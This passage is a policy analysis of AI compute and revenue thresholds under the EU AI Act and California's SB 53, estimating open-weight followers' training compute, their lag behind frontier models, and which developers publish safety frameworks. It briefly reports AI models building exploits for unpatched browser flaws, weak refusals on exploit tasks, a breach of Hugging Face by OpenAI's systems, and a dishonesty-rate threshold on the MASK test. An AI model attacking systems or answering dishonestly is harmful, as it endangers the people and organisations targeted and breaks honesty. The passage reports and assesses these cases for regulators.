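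Some public laboratories have come closer to the EU's threshold. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, trained its 180-billion-parameter Falcon model on 3.5 trillion tokens in 2023, using about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens using about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A training run less than twice as large would have passed the threshold, so a public university could plausibly be the first developer of this kind to face the EU's systemic-risk rules.

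Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, includes no model from a university, independent non-profit institute or government laboratory. The listed developer closest to a public body is Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, whose Metabrain model used an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Aramco's revenue is many times the revenue threshold.

California's threshold is much higher. A run that costs $139 million and occupies 32,000 chips for three months is beyond almost any academic budget, though a national government or a very rich donor could pay for one. OpenAI began as a non-profit, which is a reason not to assume that charities will stay small.

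### No confirmed partly covered developers

As of December 2026, no developer with revenue of $500 million or less appears to have been publicly confirmed to have passed 10^26 operations. Thinking Machines and Reflection have the means to pass that threshold, but their released models are far below it. SSI and Flapping Airplanes have disclosed too little about their training for outsiders to know whether they have passed it. Of the four, only SSI is known to have no revenue.

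Public evidence suggests that the models above the threshold come from large companies. Epoch estimates that two models, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3, exceed 10^26. Anthropic, which developed Claude Opus 4, expected SB 53 to cover the company. xAI, which developed Grok 3, is now part of SpaceX, whose rocket and satellite businesses earn billions. Other candidates on Epoch's list, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from OpenAI and Google.

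xAI's history shows how a partly covered developer could arise. The company was less than two years old when it released Grok 3 in February 2025, and it had few sales of its own. If SB 53 had been in force, the affiliate rule would probably still have made xAI a large developer, because Elon Musk also controlled SpaceX and the social network X. SSI and Thinking Machines have no such sister companies.

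A count of zero is limited evidence because Epoch's list covers only publicly disclosed models and predates more than a year of releases. A company could also have begun a training run that will pass 10^26, with no public sign until the model's release.

### Why outsiders cannot settle a company's status

The documents required by SB 53 would do little to identify a partly covered developer. Such a developer must publish a transparency report with a new model, but the report need not give the training compute or the company's revenue. The required facts can also go in an ordinary model card, which many companies publish anyway. Reports of safety incidents are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summaries that the state must produce from 2027 will be anonymous. New York and Illinois plan to publish lists of large developers, which by definition will exclude these companies.

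Independent researchers concentrate on the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of computing capacity for five of the top developers, none of them among the four start-ups.

Even companies that publish compute figures can be hard to classify. Inflection, an earlier start-up, reported that its Inflection-2 model used 10^25 operations, which equals the EU's threshold, but the presumption applies only to models that exceed it. For its next model, Inflection said only that it had used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 would make that 8.4 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold. Epoch instead lists the model at 10^25 because it outperformed Inflection-2 and Epoch assumed it had used at least as much compute.

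The lack of published figures makes it harder for California to decide whether to change its thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats which companies to cover as one of California's initial choices. The Department of Technology can ask start-ups about their training runs before making its annual recommendations, but SB 53 does not expressly let it require an answer.

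The start-ups' suppliers could provide better information. SpaceX and Nebius know how many chips Reflection rents and for how long, though SpaceX also has a rival AI business. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to identify their customers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53, which replaced it, does not, so a supplier may know that a customer has crossed the threshold without the state knowing.

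## Fast followers that need less compute

Fast followers fall outside the American framework rules, whatever their revenue, because they train with so little compute. The clearest cases are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which publish open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Their exclusion matters only if their models are close to the best ones, which is commonly measured in two ways.

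### Lag and gap

A follower's lag is the time between a leading model first reaching a score and the follower matching it. The gap is the difference between the follower's score and the best score on the date of the match.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind the leader, using an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by one day for each day a model stays the same. It scored 337, compared with 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

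A follower can be only a few months behind the leaders and still score well below them if the leaders have just made a big advance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows the same effect. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points. OpenAI had taken more than eight months to gain that many points, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best score has since risen faster, from about 159 in that May analysis to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November (Bogaart,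 Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has reported weaker results for two models than their developers did. The paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro model 3 to 6 months behind the frontier on reasoning, while CAISI puts it about 8 months behind overall. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

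### What the scores miss about dangerous capabilities

A general index averages mathematics, coding and science, but a safety framework covers a few dangerous abilities, and a model can be further behind on these than on average. The ability to carry out cyberattacks is the best measured of them. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 than Epoch had found for open-weight models in general.

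The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on two kinds of cyber test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months before it. In a simulated company network, where a model has to complete a 32-step attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer such networks and because a model with good hacking skills can still stall if it plans badly. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it did not try hard to get the best performance out of them.

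| Source | Follower | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
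| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |

The best followers are therefore three to eight months behind, depending on the model and the test. All these figures compare released models, so followers are further behind the leading companies' unreleased models.

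None of these sources measures how far the followers lag in the ability to help build a biological weapon, the risk that comes first in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the models after it

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the parameter-based formula gives:

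6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of California's. DeepSeek also reported about 2.7 million chip-hours of pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Dividing the compute by the chip-hours gives 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, about a third of an H100's peak. That is a normal rate, so the compute and chip-hour figures are consistent. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released a month later, was 130 days behind the leaders by Raschka's measure.

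DeepSeek has since come much closer to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies 9.7 × 10^24 operations for pretraining alone. Later training would only need to add about 3% to pass the threshold, and for R1 it made up roughly 20% of total training compute.

V4-Pro is therefore probably just above the threshold, but that could depend on how the EU's guidelines classify the models used to train it. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all. If the specialists count as "parent" models, DeepSeek can leave out the compute used to train them, and the total might stay below 10^25.

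DeepSeek's next model used less compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion active parameters trained on 45 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.3 × 10^24 operations, not counting later training.

The training compute of Moonshot's recent models is harder to estimate. Edwards and Emberson list an estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, but the formula uses only active parameters. If K3 activates the same share of its parameters as V4-Pro, about 3%, and was trained on as many tokens, its training used 1.7 × 10^25 operations. To pass 10^26 on that many tokens, K3 would have to activate 18% of its parameters, which would make it very expensive to run.

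Followers outside China publish less or are further behind. Raschka's page lists Amazon's Ergo at 55 billion active parameters. If it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, as V4-Pro was, its training compute would be about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. It would need about 300 trillion tokens to pass California's threshold. Amazon easily meets the revenue test, so Ergo shows that a very rich company can also release a strong model that SB 53 does not cover.

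Two Asian projects have published enough to estimate their training compute. The larger version of South Korea's A.X K2 had a training budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). If each chip ran at 40% of an assumed peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, the total would be 2.8 × 10^24 operations, about 3% of the threshold in South Korea's AI law. Japan's LLM-jp-4 includes a version with 8.59 billion parameters trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

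| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of California's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% | 4% |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | Not used | 2.8 × 10^24 | 28% | 3% |
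| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.59 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 5% | 0.5% |

Some followers have therefore probably crossed the EU's threshold since 2024, with V4-Pro and perhaps Kimi K3. Alibaba may also have crossed it with Qwen3-Max, for which Edwards and Emberson list a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. No follower discussed here is known to have crossed California's threshold, and all of these estimates are below a fifth of it.

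These developers look far from the frontier in compute. V4-Pro's pretraining used about 2% of the compute Epoch estimates for Grok 4, which is far below even Kumar and Manning's moving threshold of a tenth of the largest run.

Z.ai would fall outside California's framework duty even if it trained a much larger model, because its revenue is below the $500 million threshold. According to CAISI, its revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. If it keeps doubling, it will pass $500 million in 2028, and Z.ai could become a large frontier developer in January 2029. Investors already valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026.

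### Why followers need less

Fast followers need less compute partly because training methods and data have improved, which helps all developers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes part of that model's strength to better training data, and says that the model's later training used no new algorithms, only many more automatically generated practice tasks.

Followers also need less compute to find out what works. A leading developer runs many failed experiments before it settles on a design, and a follower that reads the results can skip them. For example, A.X K2 uses a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek invented, and its developers chose the number of "attention heads", a basic design setting, partly from Moonshot's published findings. Skipping experiments reduces a company's total research compute more than it reduces the compute used in the final training run, which is what the thresholds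 mostly count.

Distillation is more contentious, because the follower learns from a rival's answers, often against the rival's terms of use. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The accusation may be right. The article suggests that K3's poor results on cyberattacks support it, but they are weak evidence. A distilled model could well be weak where its teacher refuses to answer, but a developer that simply did little cyber training would get the same results. CAISI also estimated K3's cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

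A company can also shrink a model it already has. The Center for Data Innovation mentions quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, and pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little. Both methods keep much of the larger model's behaviour for a small fraction of what it cost to train.

Developers can save the most compute by starting from someone else's weights. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how an outside group retrained all the parameters of DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei chips. Companies also do this for commercial products. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 and said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute.

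If Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is right, Composer 2 used about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in total, of which Cursor supplied 1.7 × 10^25. Cursor's share is about three times the original model's compute, far above the EU's one-third cutoff for modified models, so Cursor could have systemic-risk duties under EU law. The total is less than a quarter of California's threshold, so Composer 2 falls below it whether or not a court counts the base model's compute.

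### How fast the required compute falls

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better training methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A tenfold reduction in that compute, from 10^26 operations to 10^25, takes about 3.3 halvings.

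In a more recent case, DeepSeek reports that its V4.1-Flash base model is comparable in knowledge, reasoning and coding to the V4-Pro base model, which is about five months older. Pretraining V4.1-Flash took 4.3 × 10^24 operations, while V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24, or 2.2 times as many.

| Evidence | Reduction per year | Time for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
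| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash | 7-fold | 1.2 years |

The DeepSeek figure comes from one pair of models, compared on tests the developer chose, so it is not a general rate. The older estimate covers many more models but ends before most of the growth in reinforcement learning. Together they suggest that in one to four years, a model below the EU's compute threshold could be as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today.

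A follower can reach the same capability with less compute sooner than either rate implies. Edwards and Emberson's data include both scores and compute estimates for some models, including two with nearly equal scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142.0 and used an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Three months later, an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with an estimated 4.0 × 10^24, about an eighth as many.

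Grok 4 is a more extreme case. It scored 147.4 in July 2025 after training that used, by a speculative estimate, 5 × 10^26 operations, five times California's threshold. About six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 after training with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, just over half the EU's threshold.

Grok 4 performed unusually poorly for its compute, so GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, also after roughly six months, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute.

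At Ho and colleagues' central rate, six months of algorithmic progress would reduce the required compute by a factor of only 1.7. The rest of the difference must come from other sources, such as errors in the estimates, waste by the leader, or the follower's use of other companies' methods and outputs. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, so nobody can say how much each contributes. But a regulator that adjusted a threshold only for general algorithmic progress would probably still miss the best followers.

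### Whether being behind makes a model safe

The case for exempting companies behind the frontier is that a follower's model, by definition, can do only what another model could already do. The leaders reach each dangerous capability first and are legally required to assess it, so the public has some months to prepare before a company with no framework offers the same capability. AISI similarly describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems.

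The followers still have weaknesses. In CAISI's tests on turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

However, a model's rank does not determine how much harm it can do. If a leading model can give expert-level help with a weapon in February, a follower that matches its ability in August can give the same help. The follower is less dangerous only if defences have improved in between, and how quickly they improve depends on the threat.

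Some cyber risks fade in a few months, because a model that can exploit a particular software flaw is not much of a threat to customers once they have installed the fix. The general ability to exploit new flaws lasts longer, because new flaws keep appearing. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. It was six to seven months behind the leading models, but that lag did not protect users, because they are exposed again each time a fix becomes public before they receive it.

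Biological risks probably fade more slowly, because defenses against a pathogen can't be sent out like a software update. New vaccines, stockpiles and controls on DNA orders can take years. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would very likely still be dangerous a year after the first such model appeared, and perhaps ten years after.

A follower can be more dangerous than the leader was at the same level of ability when its safeguards are weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove whatever safeguards it has, and the developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

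One long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help with steps that a model sometimes gets right, but not with steps it cannot do at all, and V4-Pro got less far than Opus.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip have matched frontier performance within a year. At that point hardware is no longer an obstacle either, and users do not need a cloud company that could notice misuse.

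Supporters of open-weight models reply that the models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research group, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

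Both views can be right about different victims. Hugging Face has engineers with the skills to use a new model during an attack, but most hospitals don't. The defenders' argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a model that explains how to make a pathogen does little to protect people from it.

The claim that followers are safe because they are behind is true only for threats that defenders can deal with within the lag, which is now well under a year. It also depends on how dangerous the leaders' models were at the time. A model that matches a harmless one from six months ago is harmless too, but the general indexes don't show where the danger starts.

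Under the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a developer can disregard the risk from publicly accessible information only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A large frontier developer therefore cannot disregard a risk just because DeepSeek's model gives the same answers.

The act does not apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, so help with a weapon from a model trained with 10^25 operations is not a catastrophic risk under the act, however many people the weapon could kill. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may become dangerous, but it leaves them to later legislation. The act encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models. It does not require or encourage companies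 with only smaller models to do anything.

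## Whether thresholds explain missing safety frameworks

California does not require DeepSeek or Z.ai to publish a safety framework, and neither has done so. The lack of a requirement does not fully explain why they haven't. Cohere, a Canadian company that also appears to be outside California's rules, has published a framework, and Anthropic published its own more than two years before SB 53 took effect.

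A threshold can explain a missing safety framework only if the developer falls outside SB 53. The law requires covered developers to publish a framework, so a covered developer without one would probably be in breach. Developers outside the law may still publish one voluntarily.

In this comparison, a developer is "covered" if SB 53 requires it to publish a framework, because no other law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to publish a full one. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice give their framework to the AI Office and publish a summary only if needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so outsiders may never see a company's European framework.

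### Which developers have published

Two trackers provide most of the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a promise to publish a framework for severe risks. Sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve of the twenty as having published a framework and six as not having published one. Of the other two, IBM had published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

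The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent but covers only nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. It chose companies mainly by their models' rank and their continued investment, and included at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Four of the nine had not published frameworks: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai.

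The table combines the two sources. Its second column is a judgement based on public estimates of compute and revenue, because no state publishes a list of covered developers yet.

| Developer | Must publish under SB 53 | Seoul commitments | Published framework | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Signed | Yes | Covered and published |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | Probably | Signed | Yes | Covered and published |
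| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia | Unclear, because of compute | Signed | Yes | Published, duty unclear |
| Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver | Probably not | Signed | Yes | Outside and published |
| Mistral, Z.ai | Probably not | Signed | No (June 2026) | Outside and not published |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Probably not | Not signed | No (June 2026) | Outside and not published |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | Probably not | Signed | No (December 2025) | Outside and not published |
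| Moonshot AI, Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab | Probably not | Not signed | Not on METR's list (December 2025) | Outside, publication unclear |

No developer is known to be covered and to have published no framework at all.

Excluding the two rows marked unclear, all five covered developers have published a framework, compared with four of the twelve outside the rules. If coverage and publication were unrelated, the chance of all five covered developers being among the nine publishers would be about 2%. At first sight, this is strong evidence that thresholds explain the missing frameworks.

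However, all five had published their frameworks before SB 53 applied to anyone. The legislature's findings show it knew that the major developers were already publishing frameworks when it set out to cover them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that the companies SB 53 would apply to were "basically already doing these things". Because the law was designed around developers that were already publishing, coverage and publication were likely to be strongly associated even if the law had no effect.

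Signing the Seoul commitments predicts whether a company has published a safety framework about as well as the thresholds do. All twelve companies on METR's list of publishers had signed, and the two non-signatories in the index, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have not published. But signing was not enough, since Mistral and Z.ai also signed and have not published.

### What the explanation assumes

The claim "they publish nothing because no law makes them" depends on four premises:

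1. The developer has published no framework.
2. No law requires it to publish one.
3. It would not publish one voluntarily.
4. It would publish one if a law required it.

There is good evidence that the four companies in the index had published no safety framework up to June 2026. They may still do safety work. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai signed a set of Chinese commitments, drawn up by a research institute under the industry ministry, which ask companies to assess how people could misuse AI in high-risk fields. The Future of Life Institute did not count these as frameworks because none of the three had written its own.

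The evidence is much weaker for the start-ups, for which the revenue test could matter most. Neither METR's December 2025 list nor the index covers Reflection, Thinking Machines or Safe Superintelligence. Reflection and Thinking Machines released their first models after METR's list came out.

Probably no law requires the companies that have not published a safety framework to do so, but Mistral's position in Europe is more complicated. Mistral signed the code of practice, so it has promised to write a framework. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes one of Mistral's, but the list ends in mid-2025, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models of that age into compliance. There is no public information on whether any newer Mistral model is above the threshold. Even if one is, Mistral could have met its commitment by sending its framework to the AI Office, so the lack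 of a published document does not show a breach.

DeepSeek and Alibaba may also have models above the EU threshold. According to the index, neither company has taken a public position on the code. They can comply without signing it, but if they have a covered model on the EU market and have done none of the required work, they are breaking the law, and exemption does not explain their behaviour. What they have or haven't published cannot settle whether this is the case.

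The other two premises are about what companies would do in different circumstances. The best available evidence on this is the dates of the frameworks.

### What the dates show

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023, but no law required one until the EU's duties began in August 2025. Coverage thresholds therefore cannot explain why a company had no framework in 2023 or 2024. At most, they can explain why such a company still has none.

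The Seoul signatories promised to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published that month, and xAI released a draft. This is evidence against the premise that companies publish only when a law makes them, but it is weakened by the EU AI Act, which had entered into force in August 2024. Large companies therefore already knew that they would soon have to do much of the work. Anthropic's first policy, published a month before President Biden's executive order, is the only one that clearly came before any government had set a compute threshold for AI.

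The smaller developers that published safety frameworks had less reason to expect the rules to apply to them. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, had little revenue, and no public estimate puts a model from Cohere, G42, Magic or Naver above 10^26 operations. Their frameworks show that some developers publish even when the law does not require it.

Exemption could have kept a company from publishing a framework only since SB 53 took effect eleven months ago, and the index's evidence covers just the first five of those months. The four companies without frameworks had still not published one by then, but they had not published one before 2026 either, when nobody in California had a duty to. Their behaviour therefore did not change when the law began to apply to the leaders but not to them. One would expect this if exemption had removed the pressure to publish, but also if these companies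 had never intended to publish. The evidence on 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute ends before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether they remained without frameworks afterwards.

### What coverage changed for the companies that already published

SB 53 changed what some developers publish, although it does not appear to have produced any developer's first framework. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic released a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its risk threshold is about the same as SB 53's, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy, "catastrophic risk" refers to far worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence. The compliance document also applies mainly to models that Anthropic has released.

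Keeping two documents has a legal advantage, because every promise in the SB 53 framework is enforceable. A company can put more ambitious or experimental promises in a voluntary policy, where the state cannot penalise it merely for changing course. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's voluntary policy from September 2023 to the end of 2025 and five from February 2026 onwards. It is unclear whether SB 53 had anything to do with the faster pace of revision.

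xAI (2025) states that its current framework, dated December 30, 2025, two days before the deadline, complies with SB 53. The company already had a risk management framework from August 2025. The Future of Life Institute overlooked the December document and graded xAI on the August one, so its low grade for the framework calls for some caution.

Meta published a second version of its framework in April 2026 under a new name. OpenAI's April 2025 version was still current when the index closed in June 2026. Neither fact is strong evidence about SB 53's influence, because the law's annual review need not lead to an update.

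These cases offer some support for the premise that a company would publish a safety framework if a law required it. Developers with a legal duty wrote documents that match the statute. But they had already accepted the idea of a framework, and a company that has never written one may respond differently.

A company's location also matters. Mistral has an office in California and American customers, so it could not easily ignore a Californian duty. DeepSeek publishes its weights from China, and the Attorney General would probably struggle to collect a penalty from it. If California lowered its threshold far enough to cover both companies, Mistral would probably produce a framework, but DeepSeek might well not comply.

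### Thin frameworks and alleged breaches

Publishing a framework also requires little of a developer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the frameworks of twelve developers just before SB 53 took effect. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the median was about 18%. The study found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

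Numerical thresholds in a safety framework can be lenient. To deploy a model, xAI's framework requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model answers honestly under pressure. The framework is stricter on dangerous biology and chemistry, where the model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. SB 53 allows both thresholds because it lets developers set their own.

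In the index, xAI received a D for its older framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- with no framework. If expert reviewers see so little difference between a weak framework and none, counting the companies that have published one is a poor way to measure what a law has achieved. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, includes the required level of detail among the choices California must make early in implementing the law.

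A thin framework may be legal, but a covered developer breaks the law if it omits a required topic, does not follow its own framework or fails to publish the required summaries of its risk assessments. The best-known allegation is that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the accusation came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. It is not a finding by the state.

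In both OpenAI's case and DeepSeek's, the public lacks a document about catastrophic risk, but the remedies differ. If the Midas Project is right about OpenAI, California needs to enforce its existing law, and changing the thresholds would not help. Stricter enforcement would not affect DeepSeek, which has no duty under that law.

Mistral and Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and did not. That may be a good reason to distrust voluntary commitments, but neither company broke a law by missing the summit deadline.

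California has so far focused its public scrutiny on companies that have safety frameworks. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

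### How exemption could discourage publication

The simplest mechanism is that exemption removes the consequences of not publishing a framework. A large developer without one risks a lawsuit from the Attorney General, bad publicity and questions from customers about why it is breaking the law. An exempt company risks none of these. Exemption mainly protects it from being known as a lawbreaker. The fine probably matters least, because if a framework cost $5 million a year, the figure assumed earlier, a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay a single penalty of $1 million.

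Exemption can also change how people interpret the lack of a framework. Before 2026, a company without one had to explain why it was not following the leaders' practice. It can now answer that the legislature considered the question and decided that companies like it did not need one. SB 53's stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier makes this answer easier to give. Staying silent also suits a company that prefers to play down the danger of its models, because publishing a framework could suggest that they might be capable of causing a catastrophe. This could partly explain Mistral's silence, since reviewers for the index found that its leaders consistently downplay frontier risk. Being seen as behind the frontier suits a start-up less well if it is telling investors that it will soon overtake OpenAI.

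Fear of liability may be another reason some exempt companies have no published framework. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns frontier developers that misleading safety disclosures may now lead to civil liability. An exempt company might conclude that it is safer to publish nothing.

This argument is weak because SB 53's ban on false statements barely applies to exempt companies. A company below 10^26 operations could publish a framework and ignore it without violating the act, and a partly covered developer faces no civil penalty under the act. The text that AGORA reproduces also allows false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. General laws on deceptive business practices and securities fraud apply to everyone, but they already did before SB 53.

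In one respect, exemption makes it easier to publish a safety framework. A small company can copy a good framework, try it for six months and rewrite it without the justification that a large developer would have to publish. If fear of liability were the main obstacle, exempt companies would probably publish more readily than covered ones.

Exempting some developers may also affect the frameworks that others already have. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute notes that some of the new wording depends on what competitors do. One of its reviewers objected that strict application "is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". If companies read their frameworks this way, a rival without one gives them a reason to do less,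 even though they are covered by the rules and have published frameworks. The institute's index does not show that exempt rivals caused these changes, because the leading companies also compete fiercely with each other.

### Why exempt companies publish anyway

Some companies expect to be covered later. A start-up that plans to sell a large model knows roughly when its revenue will pass $500 million, and SB 53 gives it no grace period after it becomes a large developer. Writing a framework a year early gives its staff time to learn how to use it. This reason for writing one early should be strongest for companies growing quickly toward both the compute and revenue thresholds, and very weak for a company that trains small models.

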